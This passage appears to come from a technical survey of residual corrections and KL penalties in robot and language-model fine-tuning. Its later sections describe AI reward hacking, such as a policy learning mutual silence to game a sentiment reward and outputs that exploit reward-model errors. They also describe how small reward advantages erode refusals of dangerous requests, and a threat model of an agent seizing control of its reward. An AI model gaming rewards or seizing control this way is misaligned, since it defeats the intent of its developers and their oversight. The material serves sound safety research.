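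One remedy for a wrong plan is to change what the base proposes before correcting it. *RFS* (Su, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses a base that turns random noise into an action, so different starting noise can lead to a different strategy. It learns to choose the noise as well as the residual. In simulation, its success rates were at least 35 percentage points above those of methods that applied reinforcement learning to the whole noise-to-action process. The team also adapted a real arm with a multi-fingered hand. But choosing the noise only selects among things the base can already do. If the base has no suitable plan, someone has to provide one, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that the robot ask a person.

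### States the base never saw

When the residual corrects an action, it also changes the state the robot reaches next. A 1 cm nudge may give the camera a view that appeared in no demonstration, and the base policy's next action from there is little better than a guess. The residual must then correct that action too, and the robot can drift steadily further from anything the base policy learned.

*Res-HIL* uses a real robot arm to compare ResFiT, the residual method of Ankile and colleagues, with methods in which a person intervenes during training. Each method trained for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on the others. The table gives final success rates.

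| Method | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Vent lid | Cable, 2 cameras | Cable, 3 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base from 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Base from 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| ResFiT on the 100-demonstration base | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole policy trained with a person | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL on the 20-demonstration base | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

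ResFiT started from a base policy that succeeded in at least 60% of attempts and kept it frozen throughout, but its success rate ended close to zero. Its designers rely on small corrections to keep training stable, and it did work within minutes on their humanoid. *Res-HIL* does not trace the cause of each failure, but suggests that useful corrections are difficult to find by trial and error on tasks where mistakes are hard to undo.

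Its remedy is a person who takes over when the robot is heading for failure or damage and returns control once it can recover. Each takeover trains the residual in two ways. The residual learns to imitate the difference between the person's action and the base's action, and the robot's last three actions before the takeover receive penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, in that order. A simpler version with a human present but without these signals ended with success rates between 0% and 24%. On the easy peg task, removing the imitation target cut success from 100% to 20%, while removing the penalties lowered it to 92% and slowed training.

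The lid task also gives some evidence on whether a frozen base preserves a careful way of working. The robot was supposed to insert one edge first, because pushing the lid straight through could damage it. The policy trained as a whole finished every attempt but pushed the lid straight through in 16% of them. With the frozen base and residual, the robot followed the prescribed order every time but took about three times as long. Both methods had the same 20 demonstrations and a person's help, but only the residual was trained directly to imitate that person, so the frozen base may not explain the whole difference.

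*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot et al., 2026) uses human corrections to learn when the residual should act. A classifier learns to recognise the five time steps before a person would step in, and opens a gate that lets the residual act. While the gate is closed, the robot executes the base policy's action exactly, although an earlier correction may have changed the state it is in. On a real humanoid, with 12 trials per task, successes rose from 7 to 12 at stacking trays, from 3 to 7 at inserting a marker and from 2 to 8 at stacking cups.

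A gate trained on states during human corrections never opened in ten runs without a person, because a person had already altered the states it was trained on. A gate trained on the states just before corrections opened in all ten, but on the marker task it caught only 17 of 36 corrections in data held back from training.

Singh and colleagues found that simply copying the human corrections did worse, succeeding only 3 times on the trays, fewer than the uncorrected base. This seems to conflict with *Res-HIL*, where imitating the person mattered most. But *Res-HIL* combined imitation with a task reward and kept collecting new interventions as the robot's behaviour changed, while the copying policy learned from a fixed set of about eight to ten runs per task.

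Another reason to correct selectively is that a correction that helps failing attempts can push good ones off course. When Kwon and colleagues replayed one sentence's correction in all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail.

By the time a failure happens, it can also be too late to correct it. In *Improving Imitation Policies for Multi-Phase Tasks through Residual Learning Allocation*, Enwerem, Kemal and colleagues (2026) simulated a mass that passes through a channel and must cross a dock line at a speed of at most 1.0. The mass can brake at no more than 0.3 and the dock is 0.5 long, so, ignoring drag, it must enter the dock no faster than √(1.0² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.5), or about 1.14. The base policy had learned from demonstrations with more drag and could not observe the mass's speed, so the mass often arrived too fast.

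Of the 133 recorded failures, 101 occurred in the dock. Yet a good controller that took over only in the dock raised the completion rate by 14 percentage points, while one that took over in the channel raised it by 50. In a version with a longer approach, 99% of failures occurred in the dock. A residual trained only there improved completion by 8.4 points, compared with 50.1 for one trained in the phases where correction helped most.

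Their second experiment, a simulated two-armed assembly, had the opposite problem. A residual trained on releasing the part raised success from 128 to 174 of 272 attempts that began at the moment of release. Over complete attempts, the base policy succeeded in 50 of 288 and the corrected policy in 47. Only 29% of the base policy's attempts reached the release, so the expected gain over complete attempts was about 5 percentage points, too small to detect reliably.

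### A prior that is confidently wrong

A learner can also follow a prior through a KL penalty, which is harder to escape where the prior is more certain. Suppose the learned policy and the prior both choose actions from bell curves, with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀. The divergence is then

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

If the means differ by 0.2, the difference adds 2 nats to the penalty when σ₀ is 0.1 and 200 when σ₀ is 0.01. The larger penalty is reasonable if good evidence justifies the prior's small variance. But Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the variance of neural network priors shrank away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown. Training had fitted the networks to the demonstrated states without constraining their variance elsewhere.

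Besides pulling the robot strongly towards bad actions, a small σ₀ can make training fail. The penalty's pull on the learned action grows as 1/σ₀², so a tenfold drop in σ₀ makes it a hundred times stronger. Rudner and colleagues tested this by holding a prior's mean fixed and changing only its variance. As the variance fell, the penalty and the learning updates became very large, and performance stalled or collapsed.

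In a simulated task where a five-fingered hand opens a door, several priors shared a mean that succeeded about 80% of the time on its own. With variances from neural networks, including averages over several networks, the learner reached at most 20% success and later got worse. With a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises with distance from its data, the learner reached nearly 100%. The other priors failed despite a minimum variance of about 0.01, because a minimum does not make the variance rise with distance from the data.

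The Gaussian process takes more computation, raising the time for each round of training from 12 to 47 seconds on one walking task with 15,000 demonstrated steps. It also makes the penalty keep the learner close to the expert in situations near the demonstrations, but let it deviate in situations far from them. This helps a robot learn, but does little to preserve what the old policy did well in situations the demonstrations missed. Rudner and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

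Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, apply a similar idea to residuals. Their robot executes

π(s) if the base's uncertainty is below τ, and π(s) + f(s) otherwise.

The researchers measure uncertainty either by the distance from the current state to the nearest one in the demonstrations, or by how much the outputs of several copies of the base differ. The threshold τ starts high, so the residual acts only where the base's uncertainty is highest. τ then decays exponentially towards zero, and by the end the residual acts everywhere. The gate therefore protects the base's behaviour from early exploration but does not guarantee that this behaviour is preserved afterwards. When the researchers kept τ constant, the residual could not improve much on the base.

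On simulated tasks with rare rewards, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including Policy Decorator, which limits the size of the correction. In a version of one task with camera images, a residual without a gate fell to 0% success after its first updates, then recovered. Gating with several copies of the base policy avoided this early drop.

The method assumes that a confident base is also correct. On two kitchen tasks, the base had learned from recordings of undirected activity, so a state being familiar did not mean that the base's action there was right. In these tasks, gating by distance did not improve on the base, but gating by disagreement helped. This suggests that a learner can use disagreement to decide where to explore, even though Rudner and colleagues found it too unreliable for setting the strength of a penalty.

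Dodeja and colleagues trained these policies in simulation and ran each one ten times on a real arm. The corrected policies kept nearly all of their simulated performance, while the base policies performed poorly. The residual had taken over from the gate by the end of training, so these trials tested the finished policy and provided little evidence about gating as a safeguard on real hardware.

### Limits on the combined command

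As with Jeon and colleagues' walking humanoid, a base controller's own limits do not cover a residual added afterwards. The usual remedy is to place a fixed constraint layer last:

a = Π( π(s) + f(s) ),

where Π replaces a forbidden command with an allowed one. If the base commands 0.9, the residual adds 0.3 and the limit is 1.0, the motor receives 1.0. *ReCoVLA* (2026) uses this form, with a residual that switches on only when the system detects a failure. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) trains its residual in a simulation with the same execution layer and safety stops as the real robot, so that the residual learns with those limits in place.

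When limits reduce the residual's output, the learner could record the value before or after the reduction. In the example, the output was 0.3 but only 0.1 took effect. Singh and colleagues, who applied controller limits on their real humanoid, record the 0.1 so that the critic learns from the action the robot took. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose recording the 0.3 with its outcome, which treats the limiting layer as part of the environment. They have a working robot but have not yet trained the residual.

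A constraint layer prevents only what its rules describe. Enwerem and colleagues applied one to every policy they compared, so their results do not isolate its benefit. In simulated assembly, it enforced joint limits and kept the robot's forearms clear of its torso. In the docking task, it kept every acceleration within the permitted range, but there were still 133 failures, often because the mass was already moving too fast to stop.

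## How does a learned correction relate to a penalty for leaving the prior?

Language model developers often use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, and Rudner and colleagues studied one in robots. Unlike a residual on a frozen policy, the penalty leaves all of the learner's weights free to change, but the best possible policy under it is still always the prior plus a correction. The new reward sets the size of that correction, so the prior's good behavior survives only where the new reward does not outweigh it.

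### The best policy under a KL penalty

Start with the one-step case, where a language model's whole reply y counts as a single action. Let π₀ be the prior, r(y) the reward for a reply, and b a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − b · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence of π from π₀. To find the maximum, define a candidate policy by multiplying each prior probability by exp(r(y)/b) and dividing by the total, Z:

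π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b).

Solving this definition for the reward gives r(y) = b · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + b · ln Z. Substitute that into J, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = b · ln Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π* is the only maximizer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by calculus.

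Suppose the prior assigns three replies probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the second earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and b is 0.5. The second reply's weight is multiplied by e², about 7.4, and the new probabilities are 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. The first reply is still seven times as likely as the third because both earned the same reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. He adds that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

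Taking logarithms gives

ln π*(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/b − ln Z.

The last term is the same for every reply, so the ideal result of penalised fine-tuning is the prior's log-probability plus a correction of r(y)/b, even if training changed every weight. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to choose a reward that makes penalised training arrive exactly at a given target policy. The penalty alone therefore doesn't rule out any policy that gives every reply some probability, and only determines how large the reward differences must be to reach that policy.

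### Rewards that arrive later

Parking a car takes many actions, and a language model writes many tokens before anyone scores the reply, so the correction at each step must account for later rewards. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this without knowing the reward function the prior optimizes.

They assume that the prior is a maximum-entropy policy, which maximises its reward plus α times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Such a policy has the form

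π₀(a | s) = exp(Q_old(s, a)/α) / Z(s).

Here Q_old(s, a) is the total future reward, including entropy bonuses, to expect after taking action a in state s, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state s′:

Q_old(s, a) = r_old(s, a) + γ · E[ α · ln Z(s′) ],

where E averages over possible next states and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

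Now an engineer adds a reward r_new and wants the best policy for k · r_old + r_new, where k is the weight on the old reward. If the prior learned by imitating human drivers, nobody can write r_old down. Let Q_total be the value of an action under the combined reward, and let b be the new policy's entropy weight. The residual Q-function is the difference

Q_res = Q_total − k · Q_old.

Both Q_total and k · Q_old contain the term k · r_old, so the subtraction removes the old reward. The unknown Z(s′) still appears twice. Subtracting k · Q_old leaves a term −kα · ln Z(s′). Rewriting Q_total in the next state as Q_res + kα · ln π₀ + kα · ln Z(s′) adds the same quantity back, and the two cancel. What remains is the update rule

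Q_res(s, a) ← r_new(s, a) + γ · E[ b · ln Σ exp( (Q_res(s′, a′) + w · ln π₀(a′ | s′)) / b ) ],

with w = kα and the sum running over the next actions a′. The learner needs only the new reward, its current estimate of Q_res and the prior's own probabilities. Those probabilities already record how valuable each action was relative to its alternatives. The engineer doesn't know α either, but can choose w directly.

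The corrected policy is proportional to exp((Q_res + w · ln π₀)/b). When w equals b, this expression becomes π₀ · exp(Q_res/b), which is the one-step formula with Q_res in place of the reward.

Q_res can be large even where reward is rare. Suppose that, after a certain first token, the prior's replies earn reward 1 once in 100 times and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.01. With b and w both at 0.1 and γ at 1, Q_res for that token is 0.1 · ln(0.01 · e¹⁰ + 0.99), or about 0.54, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare success.

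Unlike most of the robot studies, Li, Tang and colleagues measured the old task as well as the new one. In a parking simulator, the prior reached its space in 99.1% of attempts but stayed within the lines in only 57.6%. After training with a penalty for touching the lines, the policy reached the space in 98.7% of attempts and stayed within the lines in 96.1%. With a weaker prior, trained by imitation, success at reaching the space rose from 70.9% to 83.6%, apparently because the new reward also guided the car into the space, and success at staying within the lines rose from 11.3% to 66.1%. For continuous actions such as steering, the method trains a separate network to approximate the corrected policy, so the network that drives the car contains no frozen prior.

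*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the prior's weights unchanged and makes the correction while the policy is running. Its planner samples action sequences near the prior's, predicts where each would lead, and scores each by the new reward plus w times its log-probability under the prior. It then averages the sequences, giving those with higher scores exponentially more weight. The paper tests the planner on GT Sophy 1.0, a racing program that had beaten top human players of Gran Turismo Sport but often cut across the grass. The planner reduced the program's time steps off the track from 93 per lap to 9, and to 4 after learning from about 100 further laps. Lap times rose from 117.8 seconds to about 123.

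Without the log-probability term, the planner left the track at the first corner and never finished a lap. The new reward only discouraged leaving the track, so even a parked car would satisfy it. In three of four simpler simulations, though, omitting the term made almost no difference. It mattered in the fourth, where the old reward was for moving in one direction and the new reward was for moving perpendicular to it.

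A person can also supply the new reward indirectly. In *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), someone watches the prior policy and takes over when it does something unwelcome. The algorithm infers only the difference between that person's reward and the prior's, then applies residual Q-learning. In a simulated bottle-pushing task with a scripted expert, the resulting policy scored −140 on the expert's reward, compared with −214 for a similar method that inferred the whole reward and −116 for the expert. MEReQ also needed fewer interventions in tests with a person, including one on a real robot arm, but each method had only three trials.

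### When the penalty stands for the old reward

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, interpret the ordinary KL penalty in the same terms. At each step, a penalised learner receives r_new − b · ln(π/π₀). This is the new reward, plus b times the prior's log-probability, plus an entropy bonus with weight b. If the prior is an optimal maximum-entropy policy, its log-probability satisfies

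α · ln π₀(a | s) = r_old(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ] − V(s),

where V(s) = α · ln Z(s) is the value of being in state s. Over a whole episode, the V(s′) from one step cancels the −V(s) from the next. Only the total old reward remains, minus the value of the starting state, which the learner cannot change. So if b equals α, the penalised learner maximises the old reward plus the new one, even though the old reward appears nowhere in its training. If b differs from α, the old reward counts b/α times as much.

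The developers of a language model trained purely by imitating text never wrote down a reward, but it is always possible to construct one, because any policy π₀ that gives every action some probability is the optimal maximum-entropy policy for the reward α · ln π₀(a | s). That reward only describes the model's habits, so a penalty based on it protects a confidently stated falsehood as strongly as an equally confident refusal.

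Preference learning comes closer to the assumptions, since it does use a reward, r₁, which usually comes from human judgements. Developers typically train with a KL penalty of weight b₁ towards an earlier model π_ref. The reward that this model maximises is therefore r₁ + b₁ · ln π_ref, a mixture of human preferences and imitated text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Adapter*, use this equivalence to carry residual Q-learning over to language models. If a second round of training adds a reward r₂ with weight b, and both rounds reach their optimum, the final policy in the one-step case is

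ln π = ln π_ref + r₁/b₁ + r₂/b − constant.

If b₁ is 0.1 and b is 0.01, one point of the new reward counts as much as ten points of the reward used to train the model to refuse. The old and new rewards simply add together only if b₁ and b are equal, and nothing in ordinary practice makes them equal.

Neither kind of training reliably reaches its optimum. Li, Tang and colleagues also point out that the prior must be a good guide in the situations the corrected policy encounters, which may differ from those the prior learned in. Robots face the same problem in unfamiliar states, though here the unreliable part is the prior's log-probability.

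In their parking experiments, the learner never found a policy that could still park well when they added a KL penalty to the new reward. They argue that a policy can be close to the prior in probability and still lack the skill to finish the prior's task. But they also prove that residual Q-learning is equivalent to adding w · ln π₀ to the reward, and the same standard algorithm failed on that version too. At least part of the failure therefore came from the difficulty of the training problem rather than its objective.

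### Outbidding a refusal

The one-step formula gives a price for each disposition. Consider a model that refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time. Its log-odds in favour of refusing, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Under the best penalised policy,

new log-odds = old log-odds − (reward for complying − reward for refusing)/b.

When b is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.46 for complying makes complying and refusing equally likely. An advantage of 1 lowers the log-odds of refusal to −5.4 and the refusal rate to 0.45%. Such an advantage could come from a reward model that scores detailed, responsive answers above short refusals, even if nobody intended to reward harm.

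A much safer prior takes surprisingly little extra advantage to overcome. If a model complies once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, the log-odds against complying are 9.2, so an advantage of 0.92 is enough to make complying and refusing equally likely. The same arithmetic applies to ways of solving a problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses it to explain how training can concentrate almost entirely on the highest-reward strategy, even if the prior seldom used it.

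If refusing and complying earn the same reward, the log-odds do not change at all, however small b is. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, build their theory of safe fine-tuning on this point. They bound the change in a model's safety rate by

|Cov(safety, exp(r/b))| / E[exp(r/b)],

where the covariance and the average are taken over the prior's possible outputs. If reward and safety are statistically independent, the bound is zero. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems might come close to this, since it gives no credit for instructions on making poison. When reward and safety do conflict, the bound offers little comfort. In the refusal example with an advantage of 1, it allows a loss of 98.6 percentage points, which is exactly the loss that occurs.

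Cho and colleagues then compared models before and after training. Training with rewards for verifiably correct answers lowered the share of harmful replies by about 3 percentage points on average, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it by about 25. Results varied between models. On one set of 1,000 harmful prompts, the share fell from 63% to 38% for a mathematics model but rose from 10% to 16% for a larger model already trained to follow instructions.

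The penalty probably did little to protect refusals in these experiments. For the models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, b was 0.0001 or 0.001. Even at the larger value, a reward advantage of 0.0046 for complying would have been enough to lower a 99% refusal rate to about 50%. Refusals more likely survived because the reward had little to do with harmful requests, and early stopping may have helped.

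### What freezing adds in practice

This mathematics does not require frozen weights. Full fine-tuning and a residual have the same optimum under the same penalty, if both can represent it. A residual trained without a penalty has b = 0, and its ideal policy keeps nothing of the prior wherever one action earns more than another. Dymetman notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some recent work on training language models to reason recommends dropping the penalty.

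Freezing the base keeps the original policy recoverable, as does saving a copy, which penalised training needs anyway to compute the divergence. That copy must stay fixed for the penalty to measure divergence from the original policy. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) gives an example using bell curves with standard deviation 1. If each update moves the mean by 0.1 and training measures divergence only from the previous version, the measured divergence is 0.005 nats per update. After 100 updates, the mean has moved by 10 and the divergence from the original is 50 nats, a hundred times the sum of the per-update divergences.

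A separate correction can also be scaled without retraining. In the refusal example, a reward advantage of 1 with b at 0.1 produces a correction of 10 to the log-odds. Applying half of that correction gives a refusal rate of 40%, a quarter gives 89%, and none gives the original 99%. In the one-step case, halving the correction has the same effect as doubling b. Over many steps this is only approximate, because Q_res also depends on b. A developer could do something similar with a fully retrained model by scaling the difference between its logits and those of the saved original, but that requires running two large models.

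The larger practical difference may come from imperfect training. Suppose the reward is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. As b shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the prior restricted to valid outputs, with their relative odds unchanged. Dymetman shows why a model that cannot represent this ideal may end up far from it. In his example, one policy is 93% valid and otherwise stays close to the ideal, while another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When b is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the penalised objective, because its gain in validity outweighs the penalty for its distance from the prior.

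A small residual is this kind of limited model, so the ideal formula may describe it poorly. But a residual that starts at zero may never get near its optimum. If training in the refusal example stopped when the correction had reached 2 instead of 10, the model would still refuse 93% of the time. Stopping full fine-tuning early can have the same effect, so we can't tell from the formula which method loses more refusals for the same task gain.

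## What does a limit on the correction guarantee?

A penalty discourages large corrections but still allows them. A designer can instead impose a hard limit, as Yuan and colleagues did when they kept each component of a robot's residual between −α and α. A hard limit gives a guarantee about the corrected policy that holds for any reward and any training outcome. The strength of that guarantee depends on whether the limit applies to single tokens or whole answers, and whether it covers the worst case or only the average.

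### A limit on each logit

Suppose every correction to a logit lies between −c and c. If the base gives token i a probability pᵢ and the correction to its logit is cᵢ, the corrected probability is

p′ᵢ = pᵢ · exp(cᵢ) / Σ pⱼ · exp(cⱼ).

The numerator is at most pᵢ · exp(c). The denominator is an average of the factors exp(cⱼ), weighted by the base's probabilities, so it is at least exp(−c). Dividing one by the other gives

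p′ᵢ ≤ pᵢ · exp(2c),

and the same argument with the signs reversed shows that p′ᵢ is at least pᵢ · exp(−2c).

A token's probability increases most when its logit rises by c and all the others fall by c. The increase falls slightly short of the bound because the probabilities must add up to 1. A token with probability 0.001 can reach about 0.007 with c = 1 and about 0.29 with c = 3. A model that opens with a refusal 99% of the time will still do so at least 93% of the time with c = 1, but with c = 2.3 the guarantee drops to about 50%.

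The per-token factors multiply over a whole answer. Even with c = 0.1, the probability of a 100-token answer can rise by a factor of up to exp(2 × 0.1 × 100) = exp(20), or about 490 million. If the base writes a harmful answer to some request once in a million attempts, the bound does not rule out a corrected model that writes one every time, so it guarantees almost nothing about whole answers. Keeping the factor down to 100 over 100 tokens would require a c of about 0.023, which lets a token's probability rise only from 50% to 51.2%.

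### A limit on whole answers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits the probability of the whole course of action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

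The guarantee takes one line to prove. Picking from the top share q makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base π₀. If h(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

Σ π(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · h(a).

Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the base's expected harm, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. The proof uses only the limit on the ratio, so it covers any corrected policy that has the same limit. A developer could get the guarantee for a language model without training anything, by drawing 100 complete answers from the base and keeping the best. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability is at most 100 times its probability under the base.

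The guarantee depends above all on the base rarely doing serious harm. With a limit of a factor of 100, a base that does serious harm once in a million attempts could do it up to once in 10,000 after the correction, while one that does harm in 2% of attempts could do it every time.

*When to use quantilization* examines the other assumptions by splitting the true reward into a part the designers wrote down and a part they left out. If the hidden part can only be negative, and its average under the base is small, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result. If the hidden part can also be enormously positive, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might stop taking rare actions whose hidden benefits had offset the base's harm. The essay adds that maximizing the reward plus a bonus for actions that are likely under the base gives no such protection, because this method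 tends to settle on a single action, which could carry all the hidden harm. The KL-optimal policy of the previous section spreads its choices instead. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, it makes no answer more than exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as under the base.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions and picks from the better half of the options each time. Each decision is at most twice as likely as under the base, but the whole sequence can be over a million times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many-step problems by assuming that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption is doubtful for language, since every sentence of a recipe for poison might be harmless alone.

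### A budget in nats

A KL budget limits the average logarithm of the ratio and leaves its largest value free. Suppose an event has probability p under the base and p′ under the corrected policy. Grouping outcomes together can never increase a divergence, so the full divergence of the corrected policy from the base is at least

p′ · ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

A correction that raises the event's probability and leaves all other relative odds unchanged has exactly this divergence. A divergence limit of 10 nats allows an event with a probability of one in a million to rise to about 76%, and even a limit of 0.1 nats allows it to rise to 1.2%. Limiting the probability ratio itself to exp(10) would have kept the same event below 2.3%.

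Still, for the logit limit, the KL calculation gives a better guarantee than the worst-case factor. If t is the fraction of the correction applied, the KL divergence grows with t at a rate of t times the variance of the corrections. That variance is at most c², because the corrections lie between −c and c. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a divergence of at most c²/2 nats per token.

With c = 0.1, that is 0.005 nats per token, or 0.5 nats over 100 tokens. The probability of the one-in-a-million event can then rise to at most about 5%, whereas the factor of 490 million set no limit below 100%. But this guarantee also weakens as answers get longer. Over 3,000 tokens the limit is 15 nats, and 13.8 are enough to make the event certain.

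### When the base is an imitation

The discussion so far has assumed that the base is the policy worth staying close to. But a language model's base is usually an imitation of people, and a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitation takes it 1% of the time because its data did not rule the action out. A policy identical to the imitation then has infinite divergence from the person, even though its divergence from the imitation is zero.

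Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap can make a KL limit nearly useless in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. The imitator initially gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, then updates the weights as data arrive.

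Any hypothesis that fits the data can be extended with a clause that predicts high-reward behavior after some event that has never happened. The extended hypothesis fits the past data equally well, so it loses weight only for its extra length. If the clause takes 20 bits, the extended hypotheses keep at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, of the imitator's posterior weight. Once the event happens, a policy can follow the clause for as long as it runs, and its total KL divergence from the imitator after the event is at most 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats.

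The bound holds even if the person would never behave that way. It matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires something bad, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and they prove that this number falls extremely slowly. The robot priors that Rudner and colleagues studied failed because they were too certain away from their data, but here the base is properly uncertain and the learner exploits that uncertainty.

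Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an openly available language model, played a student and a trained policy played the teacher. The policy earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. It took the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers as input, and its design guaranteed that its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation stayed within a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They had first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but weak penalties no longer restrained the policy once it found a rewarding strategy, and strong ones prevented it from learning at all.

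With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence reliably produced reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy moved the same way, but less successfully. A separate language model judged the unmodified Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

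In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple and probably earns close to the highest possible reward, but its simplicity doesn't come from being optimal, so the experiment did not test whether the best strategies tend to be simple. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about better imitators in general.

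One proposal is to replace the base with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. If three such hypotheses put an action at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it gets 0. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as one of the leading hypotheses describes the imitated person correctly, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. In theory, the requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has a practical version for language models.

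Limiting total variation distance does not solve the problem. This distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the destination was. Moving 1% of the probability onto an action that the person never takes produces a total variation distance of only 0.01, but an infinite KL divergence from the person's policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even when the base is the trusted policy itself.

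### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A KL limit can also fail because of errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Whether the limit fails depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

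Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that behaves almost exactly like the base but produces outputs with errors above t slightly more often, with a total probability of k/t. Those outputs alone add at least k to the average measured reward. The divergence from the base is roughly

(k/t) · ln( (k/t) / P(X > t) ).

Let k be 10, and suppose that errors above t have a heavy-tailed base probability of 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the policy produces such outputs 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it produces them 0.001% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The gain in average reward is at least 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, where the base probability is exp(−t), the same two policies would each have a divergence of about 10 nats.

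When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get a huge measured reward while barely diverging from the base policy. These policies nearly always behave like the base, so if true value is light-tailed, theirs is no better than the base's. The formula for the KL-optimal policy also fails in this case because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best penalized policy reaches any desired level of true value if the penalty is weak enough. To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised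 the average reward by less than 0.03.

This makes the catastrophic version look unlikely for those two models. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the independence assumption is probably false. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing a learned reward eventually lowered true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad in other ways. Their theorem shows that harmful low-divergence policies exist, but whether training reaches one depends on the training process.

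A bounded reward removes this loophole. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 otherwise, a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers can add at most 0.00001 to the average. But artificially bounding a reward can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would ignore the difference between large losses and ruinous ones.

### Small changes that add up

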